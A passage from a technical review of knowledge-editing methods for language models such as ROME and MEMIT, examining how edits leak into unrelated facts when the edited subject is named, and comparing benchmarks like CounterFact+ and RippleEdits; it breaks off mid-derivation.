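Liu, Xu and colleagues found that the usual specificity scores correlated only weakly with the strength of the term that editing methods include to protect other facts. They recommend measuring how far the edited model's predictions move from the unedited model's, without reference to a fixed answer. This measure also works for questions that the model got wrong before the edit.

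Detecting this leakage requires prompts that mention the edited subject, even with a better measure. On CounterFact's original neighbourhood prompts, the KL measure of Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues still ranked ROME well ahead of FT-L in GPT-2 XL. The order reversed only on CounterFact+, whose prompts mention the subject. For this kind of leakage, the choice of prompts mattered more than the number of words the measure compared.

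### The prompts that did name the subject

CounterFact's generation prompts do mention the edited subject, but Meng and colleagues used them to see how far the new fact spread. They had the edited model continue each prompt with a longer passage, then compared these passages with Wikipedia articles about subjects that really have the new property. For Darrieux, these would be articles about people whose mother tongue is English.

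The comparison uses TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often each word occurs in it and gives more weight to words that are rare in other texts. The consistency score is the cosine similarity between the two representations, so it rises when the passages share distinctive words with the articles. ROME raised the score from 31.9 to 41.9 on GPT-2 XL and from 29.8 to 43.0 on GPT-J.

Much of this increase is probably legitimate. In another record, the edit changes the location of Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow, and one of the generation prompts begins "One can get to Gazi University's headquarters by navigating". If the edit worked, the continuation should be about Glasgow.

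The prompt "Danielle Darrieux was born in" is a more doubtful case. She was born in Bordeaux, and changing her mother tongue doesn't imply changing her birthplace. If the edited model continues with London and a childhood in England, its text will probably share more words with articles about English speakers than a passage about Bordeaux would. The consistency score would then rise because the model got another fact wrong. This is an inference from the definition of the score, and the published averages don't show how often it happened.

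The generated text examples raise the same difficulty. Before an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he often collaborated with his wife, Marie Curie, on radiation research. After ROME's edit, it named the physician Joseph Lister as his collaborator. This replaced a true statement about whom Curie worked with, although changing his field needn't change his marriage or his collaboration with Marie. Meng and colleagues present the new text as successful generalisation, and a doctor might well work with other doctors. The specificity check in this example was about another physicist, Robert Millikan. ROME left his field unchanged, while MEND's edit moved him into medicine.

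Meng and colleagues also asked 15 volunteers to compare text from models edited with ROME and with FT-L, using 50 inserted facts. The volunteers were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's text as FT-L's when asked which was more consistent with the inserted fact. They also compared fluency, but they did not judge whether the edits had changed other facts about the subject.

### When should a prompt about the subject get a new answer?

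On their project page, Meng and colleagues illustrate specificity only with other subjects. In their example, a model that learns that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome shouldn't also place every other tourist attraction there. They treat questions about the tower itself as tests of generalisation. The model should give directions to Rome when asked how to reach the tower from Berlin, and should list Roman sights as nearby.

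Another of their generalisation tests uses the prompt "What is there to eat near the Space Needle?" If an edit has moved the Space Needle to Rome, the answer should change, and a model that still recommends restaurants in Seattle has not generalised the edit. But the answer to "Who designed the Space Needle?" should stay the same. Both prompts contain the same name, and the edit acts almost equally strongly on both, so the test has to specify which answers ought to change.

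Neighbourhood prompts are practical because a database query can supply thousands of them, and their right answers don't depend on the edit. For the subject's other facts, someone would have to judge record by record whether the edit changes the right answer.

The neighbourhood test also suited Meng and colleagues' question about how models store knowledge, which was whether a change in one MLP could carry over to new wordings while remaining specific to the subject. Other subjects are the right comparison for that question. None of the five existing benchmarks they surveyed tested for bleedover. The team also noticed damage to the edited subject in their own samples, and described essence drift as a form of bleedover that is hard to detect with numbers.

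NS is misleading when read as a general measure of side effects. Researchers still report it as "specificity". *MetaKE* (2026) and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) both use the two-object comparison on neighbourhood prompts for CounterFact, along with a version of the consistency score.

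## What happens when a prompt about something else mentions the edited subject?

An edited model often answers with the edited object when a prompt about something else mentions the edited subject. After ROME's edits to GPT-J, the true answer remained more likely than the edited one on 79% of CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, but on only 33% when the edited statement preceded the prompt. Part of that drop is unrelated to editing, and the rest varies widely between models.

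### Early reports of "loud facts"

People who tried ROME by hand noticed the problem before any benchmark measured it. *But is it really in Rome*, a LessWrong post based mostly on work with GPT-2, describes an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome. Given "The famous tower in Paris is called the", the edited model continued "Eiffel Tower. It's in Rome." The prompt doesn't contain the tower's name, so the model first wrote "Eiffel Tower", as it would have before the edit. Once the model had written the name, the edit took effect and the model put the tower in Rome, even though the prompt had put it in Paris.

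After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, GPT-2 mentioned Rome in response to prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is" much more often than it had mentioned Paris before the edit. This suggests that the new fact was stronger than the old one, though the pattern was less clear when edits moved the tower to other places. The extra mentions of Rome aren't leakage, since the edit was meant to put the tower there.

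The post also shows that the effect depends closely on the subject's name. After an edit that changed Jeff Bezos's mother tongue to French, the model brought up French every time a prompt named him. When the prompt called him "the founder of Amazon" instead, the model answered "Spanish", which is neither his real mother tongue nor the one the edit inserted.

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and Hölscher found this leakage at a research hackathon, and *Results from the interpretability hackathon* prints their abstract. They edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome, then gave it the prompt "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", which the model completed with "Rome". They called this the problem of "loud facts". Their abstract claims that any mention of the Louvre has this effect on completely unrelated prompts, which is far more than one example can support.

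The same edit did not make the model place the Louvre in Italy, even though that follows from the new location. It only changed a fact that had no reason to change. The team also tried fine-tuning, which seemed to handle the step from Rome to Italy. Fine-tuning still produced loud facts, but less often.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who commented on the entries, thought it should be much easier to overfit a model to one task than to edit a fact and preserve everything else. He added that the ROME paper's tests were still better than those in other papers. The abstract only proposed a harder test, which became CounterFact+, and predicted that it would detect loud facts.

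### How CounterFact+ works

With the edited statement in front, as Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues designed the benchmark, a neighbourhood prompt for the Darrieux edit becomes:

"The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is"

The right answer is still "French", and the Neighbourhood Score (NS) is calculated as before. The researchers call the benchmark dynamic because its prompts depend on the edit under test, whereas CounterFact's stay fixed once chosen.

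They tested ROME, MEMIT and FT-L on GPT-2-medium, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but gave no MEMIT results for GPT-2-medium. Each edited model contained a single edit, even with MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues designed for thousands of edits.

CounterFact+ is narrower than the Obama example suggests. Every question uses the edited relation, and every right answer is the object that the edit removed. A model that answers "English" for Montesquieu has given him another person's mother tongue, so its wrong answer is still a language. The benchmark doesn't test whether mentioning an actress can affect the answer to an unrelated question, such as what the capital of Peru is.

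### The scores with the name in the prompt

The table gives NS as a percentage. The last column shows how much more NS fell for each edited model than for the unedited model when the statement was added.

| Model | Editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Fall | Fall beyond the unedited model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | None | 75 | 46 | 29 | – |
| | ROME | 72 | 11 | 61 | 32 |
| | FT-L | 52 | 21 | 31 | 2 |
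| GPT-2 XL | None | 78 | 52 | 26 | – |
| | ROME | 76 | 14 | 62 | 36 |
| | MEMIT | 77 | 32 | 45 | 19 |
| | FT-L | 71 | 38 | 33 | 7 |
| GPT-J | None | 83 | 63 | 20 | – |
| | ROME | 79 | 33 | 46 | 26 |
| | MEMIT | 82 | 40 | 42 | 22 |
| | FT-L | 79 | 54 | 25 | 5 |

ROME and MEMIT matched or beat FT-L in every model on CounterFact, but on CounterFact+ FT-L scored highest of the three editors and ROME lowest. The 99% confidence intervals extend only about a point around each score, so sampling noise can't explain the reversal.

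The errors were often large. In GPT-2 XL with ROME, the true object was on average 4 percentage points more likely than the edited one on CounterFact, but 38 points less likely on CounterFact+. In GPT-J, it went from 5 points more likely to 12 points less likely. MEMIT's errors were smaller. On CounterFact+, the true object was 6 points less likely than the edited one in GPT-2 XL and 2 points less likely in GPT-J.

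FT-L's good result may partly reflect weak edits, which have less effect on other prompts. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues note that its edits generalize less well to paraphrases than those of ROME and MEMIT. In GPT-2-medium, the extra fall of 2 points also understates FT-L's side effects, since FT-L had already lowered NS from 75 to 52 on prompts that never mention the subject.

### How much of the fall comes from the added sentence?

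The unedited models also did 20 to 29 points worse on CounterFact+, although they contain no edit to leak. The added sentence ends with the edited object, and language models tend to repeat words that appeared recently in the prompt. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggest this recency bias as the likely cause.

The simplest correction is the subtraction in the table's last column, which leaves 26 points for ROME in GPT-J and 36 in GPT-2 XL. It assumes that the sentence would make the edited model fail on as many prompts as it does the unedited one. This may understate the edit's effect, because the edit alone might also have caused some of the failures that the subtraction attributes to the sentence.

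Another way is to compare the two models only with the sentence present. In GPT-J the score was 63% without an edit and 33% with ROME, a net loss of nearly half of the prompts that the unedited model still got right. In GPT-2 XL it fell from 52% to 14%, a net loss of almost three quarters. This comparison has the opposite weakness, because it includes the few points lost under ROME even when the subject isn't mentioned, along with any interaction between the edit and the sentence. Such an interaction may well exist, since the sentence contradicts what the unedited model learned about Darrieux and agrees with what the edited model now predicts.

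The probabilities are another reason to think that recency isn't the whole explanation. The added sentence raised the true object's average lead from 7 to 11 points in the unedited GPT-J, even though NS fell, but lowered it by 17 points in the model edited with ROME. The rise in the unedited model probably occurred because the sentence showed that the next word should be a language, which made both "French" and "English" more likely.

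None of this isolates the subject's name. The added sentence contains the name, the edited relation and the edited object, and CounterFact+ always adds all three together. Two changes to the prompt would separate them:

- "Danielle Darrieux is well known. The native language of Montesquieu is" keeps the name but leaves out the relation and the object. If the edited model still favours "English" more than the unedited model does, the name is enough to cause leakage.
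- "The mother tongue of Meryl Streep is English. The native language of Montesquieu is" keeps the relation and the object but replaces the name. If the edited model does much worse after the sentence about Darrieux than after this one, and the unedited model doesn't, the edited name is responsible for the difference.

The second kind of prompt would be easy to produce because CounterFact's records already list subjects for which the edited object is correct, such as Streep and George Orwell in the Darrieux record. The hackathon prompt, "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", is of the first kind, since it mentions neither Rome nor the museum's location. It is better evidence about the name's effect than any single CounterFact+ prompt, but it is only one prompt chosen by hand.

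The wording of the question may matter too. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* describes experiments in which a false statement in the prompt competes with a fact stored in an unedited model. The false word's score fell markedly when the prompt no longer repeated the statement word for word. In the Darrieux record, only two of the ten neighbourhood prompts begin with "The mother tongue of", as the added sentence does. If plain copying causes most of the unedited model's losses, those losses should be concentrated in prompts like these two. Anyone with the benchmark could check this without making an edit.

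### Measuring the whole distribution

Neighbourhood KL divergence (NKL) avoids much of the recency problem, because it compares the edited model with the unedited one on the same prompt. Both models read the added sentence, so its ordinary effect is in both sets of predictions. For each prompt,

NKL = Σ P(w) log( P(w) / P\*(w) )

where the sum runs over every word w in the model's vocabulary, P is the unedited model's prediction and P\* is the edited model's. The benchmark reports the average over prompts.

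The two invented Louvre edits from the previous section passed NS even though they made "Vatican" the most likely answer. If the probabilities of the words outside that table shrink in proportion, the KL divergence is 0.70 for edit A and 0.60 for edit B, so this measure detects both edits.

The published NKL values are much smaller than this. The largest is 0.000033, for ROME in GPT-2 XL on CounterFact+, and it can't be the average of the sum defined above. On the same prompts the true object led by an average of 8 points in the unedited model and trailed by 38 in the edited one, a swing of 0.46. The total variation distance between two distributions, which is half the sum of all the changes in probability, must then average at least 0.23. Pinsker's inequality states that KL divergence is at least twice the square of that distance:

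2 × 0.23² ≈ 0.11

This is more than 3,000 times the published value. The calculation treats each object as a single token, but some answers being longer wouldn't explain so large a gap. A likely explanation is that the evaluation code averaged over the vocabulary instead of summing as in the formula. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and multiplying 0.000033 by 50,000 gives 1.65, a plausible size for such a large change in the predictions.

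Ratios are safe to interpret because a constant factor cancels out. The table shows how many times larger NKL was on CounterFact+ than on CounterFact.

| Editor | GPT-2-medium | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 16 | 22 | 5 |
| MEMIT | – | 31 | 11 |
| FT-L | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

With FT-L, the edited model differed from the original by nearly the same amount whether or not the prompt mentioned the subject. With ROME and MEMIT, the difference was many times larger when the prompt mentioned the subject, as the edit gain predicts for a change that depends on the subject's name.

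MEMIT's ratios are the highest because its edits had so little effect on the original prompts. On CounterFact+ itself, FT-L had the best NS in all three models. In GPT-2 XL, MEMIT's NS was 6 points worse than FT-L's, but its NKL was slightly lower (9.0 against 9.5 millionths). In GPT-J, MEMIT's NKL was almost twice FT-L's.

In the original Louvre example, the edit also raised the model's highest logit, the raw score a model gives a word before converting the scores to probabilities. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues take this as a sign that ROME did more than replace "Paris" with "Rome".

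### Do larger and newer models leak less?

Results from 2023 gave some reason to hope that the problem would shrink in larger models. With ROME, the neighborhood score (NS) on CounterFact+ was 11% in GPT-2-medium, 14% in GPT-2 XL and 33% in GPT-J, the largest of the three. But the unedited models' scores also rose with size, from 46% to 63%, and editing lowered the score more in GPT-2 XL than in GPT-2-medium. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues called the evidence preliminary and left open whether the problem would disappear in very large models.

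*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* repeated the test in 2025 with models of up to 20 billion weights. Its distracting-neighbour score is NS with the edited sentence in front of each prompt, as in CounterFact+. The researchers used 1,683 edits, half from CounterFact and half from a set of false facts about popular Wikipedia subjects. They had GPT-4 judge whether each neighbour was related to the edited subject, to leave out prompts whose answers the edit might reasonably change.

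The table gives each model's score. The number in brackets is the model's fall from NS minus the unedited model's fall, in percentage points.

| Model | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | PMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights) | 56.0 | 47.1 (8) | 32.6 (21) | 49.1 (6) |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 62.0 | 30.4 (29) | 38.0 (23) | 39.8 (21) |
| Llama-3-8B | 64.3 | 52.2 (7) | 30.6 (29) | 32.1 (26) |
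| Llama-2-13B | 62.6 | 55.7 (6) | 35.8 (23) | 43.3 (17) |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 58.3 | 8.8 (42) | 16.2 (39) | 7.4 (44) |

The GPT-J results agree well with those from 2023. ROME's score was 33% in the earlier study and 30.4% here, and a run on the full CounterFact dataset gave 29.4%. (The paper also prints 30.6 for MEMIT in GPT-J in another table, but that row repeats figures for Llama-3-8B.)

Model family seems to matter more than size. ROME lowered the scores of all three Llama models by 6 to 8 points more than the fall seen without an edit, compared with 29 and 42 points more for the other two models. Size doesn't explain the pattern, because the largest model leaked most under ROME and the second largest leaked least, while TinyLlama did about as well as a model seven times its size. Five models are too few to show which feature of the Llama family is responsible, or whether the cause is the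 choice of layer.

The ranking of the editors also differs between models. In GPT-J, ROME leaked more than MEMIT and PMET, as it had in 2023, but in Llama-3-8B it leaked much less than either. On this test, ROME would be the better choice for Llama-3-8B, although MEMIT and PMET are often described as improvements on it.

GPT-NeoX-20B may be a special case. ROME also lowered its ordinary NS by 8 points and its fluency score from 619 to 580, and PMET lowered the fluency score to 510, so those edits seem to have damaged the model more generally. The choice of layer could partly explain ROME's result, since the researchers edited layer 5 with ROME but layers 13 to 16 with PMET and MEMIT. But general damage can't fully explain the low distracting-neighbour scores, because MEMIT scored only 16.2% even though it left fluency almost unchanged at 615.

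An edit can lower the score without making the right answer less likely on average. When the distracting sentence came first, the true object's average probability in Llama-3-8B was 20.6% both before and after ROME's edits, yet the score fell by 12 points. The edited object must have overtaken it on some prompts by gaining probability from other words. In GPT-J, the true object's average did fall, from 13.8% to 10.5%, but the edited object's average was 24.9%.

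Methods other than ROME and its successors also leak in this way. The same researchers tested WISE, which stores its edits in a separate side memory and uses a gate to determine when to consult it. In GPT-J, its score fell from an ordinary NS of 67.1% to 5.9% on the distracting-neighbour test. MEND scored 5.4% on that test, but its ordinary NS was already only 11.8%, so mentioning the edited subject could not lower it much further.

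The effect was much smaller in a run on 2,532 edits from zsRE and a set of recent Wikipedia facts, where the score fell from 35.4% without an edit to 31.8% with ROME. Edits may leak less when the prompts are questions, but the unedited model already failed on nearly two thirds of these prompts, so the score had less room to fall.

Llama-3-8B, released in 2024, is the newest model in either study. The results vary so much between models of similar size that they are a poor basis for predicting what the same edit would do in a current model.

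### Questions with no link to the edit

CounterFact+ and the distracting-neighbour score both use prompts about the edited relation. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* ran a test closer to the Obama example. It put the edited sentence before questions unrelated to the edited fact, taken from PIQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday physical reasoning.

The researchers conclude that mentioning the edited subject also harms performance on unrelated tasks, but for ROME the drop is clear in only one model, GPT-NeoX-20B, where accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. In the other four models, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point in either direction. In GPT-J, where the edited sentence greatly worsened results on neighbourhood prompts, accuracy was 74.1% without an edit and 74.4% with one. PMET lowered accuracy further in GPT-NeoX-20B, to 64.7%, but by about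 a percentage point at most in the other models.

PIQA may be unable to detect loud facts. The model chooses between two given answers, and an edited object such as "Rome" is unlikely to distinguish one from the other. An edit could therefore make "Rome" much more probable after a question about how to open a jar without changing the score. The results suggest that mentioning the edited subject leaves the model's general ability to compare answers mostly intact. So far, only hand-picked examples address whether the model would answer an unrelated open question with "Rome".

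### When the model writes the name itself

The edit can also take effect when the model, rather than the user, mentions the edited subject. In the LessWrong example, the edited model wrote "Eiffel Tower" and then placed it in Rome. Longer answers give a model more opportunities to do this, and any name it writes stays in the context for every later sentence.

Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues examined texts about a paragraph long in *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024). For each edit, they asked for an article about the edited subject and another about a closely related subject. If the edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the related article would be about the Champ de Mars, the Paris park next to the tower. The instructions listed properties to include, such as the park's city and nearby landmarks, so an accurate article would probably name the tower.

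They used 300 edits from CounterFact and zsRE, and rated the articles automatically on a scale from 1 to 7. The factual consistency rating measures how well an article preserves facts that were true before the edit. The table gives the average ratings for articles about the edited subject and for articles about the related one.

| Editor | GPT-J, edited subject | GPT-J, related subject | Llama-2-7b-chat, edited subject | Llama-2-7b-chat, related subject |
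|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| ROME | 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| MEMIT | 2.0 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 2.1 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| MEND | 2.4 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.6 |

ROME lowered the rating for related articles by 0.6 points in GPT-J and 0.8 in Llama-2-7b-chat. The drop was larger for articles about the edited subject itself, as expected if the edit acts at the subject's name. Rosati and colleagues call this "factual drift" and conclude that ROME and MEMIT cause more of it than other methods. Their ratings support this conclusion when the other method is MEND, but in Llama-2-7b-chat constrained fine-tuning did about as badly as ROME and MEMIT.

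MEND's good result is surprising, because in other tests it badly damaged answers to neighbourhood prompts. In Llama-2-7b-chat, its edits were less effective than ROME's, with a rating of 3.1 for reflecting the new fact, compared with 5.4. Some of MEND's apparent specificity may come from weak edits, as with FT-L's score on CounterFact+.

In one clear case of leakage between people, an edit changed the birthplace of the French actress Jeanne Moreau to Poland, and the related article then described her teacher, Denis d'Inès, as Polish too. A pupil's birthplace doesn't determine her teacher's nationality. The example comes from a review of the 200 lowest-rated outputs, so it shows one way edits can fail but not how often this happens.

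Other changes in the related articles are harder to judge. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the park beside it should perhaps be in Rome too, yet an article that moved the park would score lower on factual consistency. Rosati and colleagues chose related subjects because they share many properties with the edited one, so such cases are more likely than with CounterFact's neighbours. They acknowledge that some drift may be desirable when the edit implies it.

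The ratings are also noisy. They varied widely between articles, with standard deviations of about 2 points for related subjects. The automatic ratings are based on GPT-4's judgements and a survey of graduate students, who rated texts for just 12 edits. Agreement among the students was low (0.35 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), even after the team replaced some participants. Still, the students rated unedited text above ROME's on nearly every quality except whether it reflected the edit and stayed on topic.

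Factual consistency in these articles had almost no correlation with the usual short tests of edit success, generalisation, locality and reasoning from the edited fact (coefficients from −0.08 to 0.05). An editor's standard specificity score would therefore have done little to predict how many errors its articles contained. Rosati and colleagues didn't test CounterFact+, which names the edited subject in its prompts and might have predicted the errors better.

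The short tests also differ from ordinary use in how far the name is from the question. CounterFact+ puts the name in the sentence just before the question, while in a conversation it might have come up several pages earlier. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues list dialogue among the settings they did not test. Repeating their benchmark with neutral text between the edited statement and the question would show whether the edited fact affects the answer less as the distance grows.

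## Does changing one fact about a subject change its other facts?

ROME's edits often change other facts about the edited subject, including facts unrelated to the edit. How often this happens depends heavily on the test. After ROME's edits, GPT-J still ranked the old answer above the edited object on 48.5% of prompts about the subject's other relations in one study, but on only 11.9% in another. Both figures are based on the assumption that those other facts should have stayed the same, which isn't true of every fact about a subject.

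### Which facts should follow an edit?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, used ROME to change the footballer Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese in GPT-2 XL. The edit also changed the model's completion of "Lionel Messi plays for the club called" from "FC Barcelona" to "Shanghai Shenhua", a Chinese club.

The change to Messi's club counts as leakage, because the model already had an answer about his club and a player's native language doesn't determine where he plays. The new answer still makes some sense, since someone who knew only that a footballer was a native speaker of Chinese might guess that he played in China.

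Other cases are less clear. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tried to settle them with rules. They call the facts that should change along with an edit its ripple effect. For each relation r, they wrote by hand a set D_r of relations that depend on it. The set for "mother", for example, includes "sibling", "aunt" and "uncle". When an edit changes r, the subject's facts for the relations in D_r should change to match, and its other facts should stay the same.

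The RippleEdits benchmark tests edits on six criteria. The examples in the table come from an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | What the edited model should answer |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings now include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, now include Carminowe |
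| Subject aliasing | "Prince Roger Nelson" has the new sibling too |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

The first four criteria cover wanted changes. The last two cover unwanted changes, and of these two, relation specificity detects leakage into the subject's other facts.

The rules still depend on judgement. In another example from Cohen and colleagues, Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, and they expect his league and country of residence to change. His club determines his league, but it only makes his country of residence very likely, since a player can live across a border from his team.

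The paper gives conflicting examples of whether editing a person's sibling should change their mother. It illustrates relation specificity by saying that a new sibling shouldn't change Prince's mother. But it also gives the logical rule that a person has the same mother as their sibling, so an edit to "sibling" can give the subject a new mother. A changed answer about Prince's mother could therefore count as leakage or as correct reasoning.

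### How many of the other facts survive?

RippleEdits contains 2,000 edits that add recent facts, 1,000 that add false facts about randomly chosen subjects, and 1,000 that add false facts about popular subjects. For each edit, Cohen and colleagues took the subject's other facts from Wikidata, leaving out relations in D_r, the set of relations expected to change with the edited one. They counted only edits that worked and only questions the model answered correctly before the edit. If an edit changed none of the model's other answers, the model would therefore score 100% on relation specificity.

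The edited model could write up to 20 tokens, and its answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in them. Even on this lenient test, GPT-2 XL answered only 37.6% of the questions correctly after ROME's edits, averaged over the three sets. The average was 39.1% after MEMIT's edits and 34.4% after MEND's.

Supposing anything false might cause some of these losses. A person asked to imagine that Messi grew up speaking Chinese might well imagine a different career for him. For comparison, Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". The table gives relation specificity as a percentage.

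| Model | Subjects | ROME | New fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | Random | 38.9 | 69.6 |
| | Popular | 20.6 | 78.0 |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion weights | Random | 50.7 | 61.9 |
| | Popular | 50.8 | 74.4 |

LLaMA lost 22% of the facts about popular subjects when the prompt contained the false statement, and 79% when ROME had written it into the weights. Most of ROME's damage in that model therefore comes from how it makes the change. The two columns don't cover exactly the same questions, because each method had its own set of successful edits, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. In GPT-NeoX the gap was smaller, especially for random subjects.

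Some of the lost answers were replaced by something other than the edited object. Cohen and colleagues read 200 of ROME's failures in each of three models, drawn from all six criteria. In LLaMA, 45% of the failures were evasions such as "unknown" or "a mystery", 34.5% were wrong names or unrelated text, and 20.5% repeated the answer from before the edit. Repeating the earlier answer is correct on the relation specificity test, so failures on that test must be of the first two kinds.

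Later work has run the benchmark on newer models. *SUIT* (2025) found an even lower score for MEMIT, with only 22.0% of the other facts surviving across 100 edits to popular subjects. Something besides leakage probably went wrong in that run, because the MEMIT edits carried over to other names for the subject in only 13.1% of cases, whereas Cohen and colleagues found at least 86.8% in every setting.

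*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares masked diffusion models with autoregressive models on 100 edits to popular subjects. An edit should disturb the subject's other relations less in a masked diffusion model, because the key can depend on the relation. Relation specificity ranged from 51% to 73% in the diffusion models and from 41% to 65% in the autoregressive models, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the ranges overlap. The paper calculated the scores on different subsets of edits and draws no strong conclusion from them.

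### Comparing the old answer with the edited object

Two other studies measured a relation score, which is the share of prompts about the subject's other relations where the model gives the old or correct answer a higher probability than the edited object. This score is similar to the Neighbourhood Score, except that every prompt names the edited subject.

Liu, Liu and colleagues call their version R-Specificity. They sorted CounterFact's subjects into people, places, organisations and products. For each category they wrote several prompts by hand, using relations that never appear in CounterFact. The edited model should keep the answer that the unedited model ranked first, so the unedited model scores 100% by definition.

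This version measures whether an edit preserved the model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. Before the edit, for example, GPT-2 XL's first choice for Messi's native language was "Argentine".

The table compares R-Specificity with success on paraphrases of the edited fact, both as percentages. The figures come from 10,000 edits to GPT-2 XL and 2,000 to GPT-J.

| Editor | R-Specificity, GPT-2 XL | Paraphrases, GPT-2 XL | R-Specificity, GPT-J | Paraphrases, GPT-J |
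|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 41.1 | 96.4 | 48.5 | 99.0 |
| PMET, one layer only | 47.6 | 94.3 | 55.6 | 98.7 |
| FT-L | 74.9 | 47.8 | 89.1 | 47.4 |
| MEND | 85.6 | 53.1 | 99.2 | 51.2 |

The editing methods that did best on paraphrases did worst on the subject's other relations. A paraphrase and a question about another relation both contain the subject's name but differ from the edit prompt in their other words, so an edit that responds strongly to the name will affect both. MEMIT fits this pattern, scoring between ROME and FT-L on both measures in a separate run of 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL (61.3% on R-Specificity and 79.5% on paraphrases).

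Weak edits probably help FT-L's score here too. In Llama-2-7b, it scored 99.7% on R-Specificity, compared with 53.6% for ROME, but it made the edited object more probable than the true one on only 24.2% of the editing prompts.

In GPT-J, by contrast, 96.8% of MEND's edits worked on the editing prompt. They barely affected the subject's other relations, which ROME's edits did change, but they spread to other subjects with the same relation, so MEND again did badly on neighbourhood prompts.

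Like the Neighbourhood Score, R-Specificity compares only two answers, so it may miss some of ROME's damage. An edited model that answers "Shanghai Shenhua" still passes if "FC Barcelona" is more probable than "Chinese".

*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* treats the true answer as the one an edit should preserve. Its relation scores come from the same 1,683 edits as its distracting-neighbour test.

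| Model | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | PMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 79.7 | 11.9 | 25.8 | 27.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.7 | 29.4 | 17.4 | 19.8 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 83.8 | 15.1 | 35.2 | 12.3 |

Every edited model scored less than half as much as the unedited one. After ROME's edits, Llama-3-8B had still done fairly well on questions about other subjects, but its score fell by 63 points on questions about the edited subject.

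Many of these errors can't be reasonable consequences of the edit. The paper gives the example of a model answering "The color of Eiffel Tower is New York" after an edit that moves the tower to New York. On the relation prompts, after ROME edited GPT-J, the edited object had an average probability of 48.4%, and the true answer's average probability fell from 8.8% to 3.3%.

### Why do the two results for GPT-J differ so much?

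ROME's relation score in GPT-J was 48.5% in one study and 11.9% in the other. The edits seem to have been about equally strong, since they succeeded on 99.0% and 99.6% of paraphrases, with neighbourhood scores of 79.4% and 80.3%. The relation scores probably differ because of the prompts, the answers to preserve, or the choice of subjects.

The unedited model scored 100% in the first study and 79.7% in the second, but this difference alone explains little of the gap between the two studies' results. If the second study had kept only the prompts that the unedited GPT-J passed, ROME's score would have risen from 11.9% to at most 15% (11.9 / 79.7), assuming all of its successes were among those prompts.

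The choice of answer could matter much more. In the first study, the old answer was always the unedited model's top answer. In the second, the true answer had an average probability of just 8.8% before the edit, so on many prompts it was probably far from the top. A small rise in the edited object's probability would then be enough to overtake it. For example, an edit that raises "New York" to 12% would put it above an answer at 9% but not one at 30%.

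In principle, this could account for the whole gap. Suppose the true answer was GPT-J's first choice on a fifth of the second study's prompts, and nearly all of ROME's successes were among those. ROME's score on that fifth would then be about 60%, higher than in the first study. No one has published its actual score on such prompts, but anyone with the prompts could calculate it. There is reason to doubt that this explanation is complete, because the edited object's average probability of 48.4% is high enough to beat many first choices too.

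The relations tested in the two studies may also differ in how easily edits disturb them. Liu, Liu and colleagues deliberately chose relations that CounterFact doesn't use for its edits. The other study took its facts from CounterFact and a set based on Wikidata, so its test relations may be closer to the edited ones. Edits seem to affect similar relations more. The position of the subject's name in the prompt could also matter. It comes first in "Lionel Messi plays for the club called", but almost last in "The color of Eiffel Tower is".

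The subject's popularity may also be a cause. Half of the second study's edits concern popular Wikipedia subjects, and these edits did worse on RippleEdits in two of the three models where the comparison is possible. Under ROME, LLaMA's relation specificity was 38.9% for random subjects and 20.6% for popular ones. GPT-2 XL's was 18.5% for popular subjects and averaged about 47% for the other two sets. GPT-NeoX showed no difference.

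The first score describes answers that the model ranked first, and the second includes many that it barely preferred, so neither is a general rate of damage.

### Two edits to the same subject

Updating several facts about a subject, or restoring a fact that an edit has damaged, takes more than one edit. With ROME, a second edit to the same subject tends to undo the first because both use nearly the same key.

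Suppose that the two keys are exactly the same vector, k, and that the edits insert the values v₁ and v₂. After the first edit the matrix is W₁, and W₁k = v₁. The second edit adds its own change to every key x, in proportion to the edit gain g(x):

W₂x = W₁x + g(x)(v₂ − v₁)

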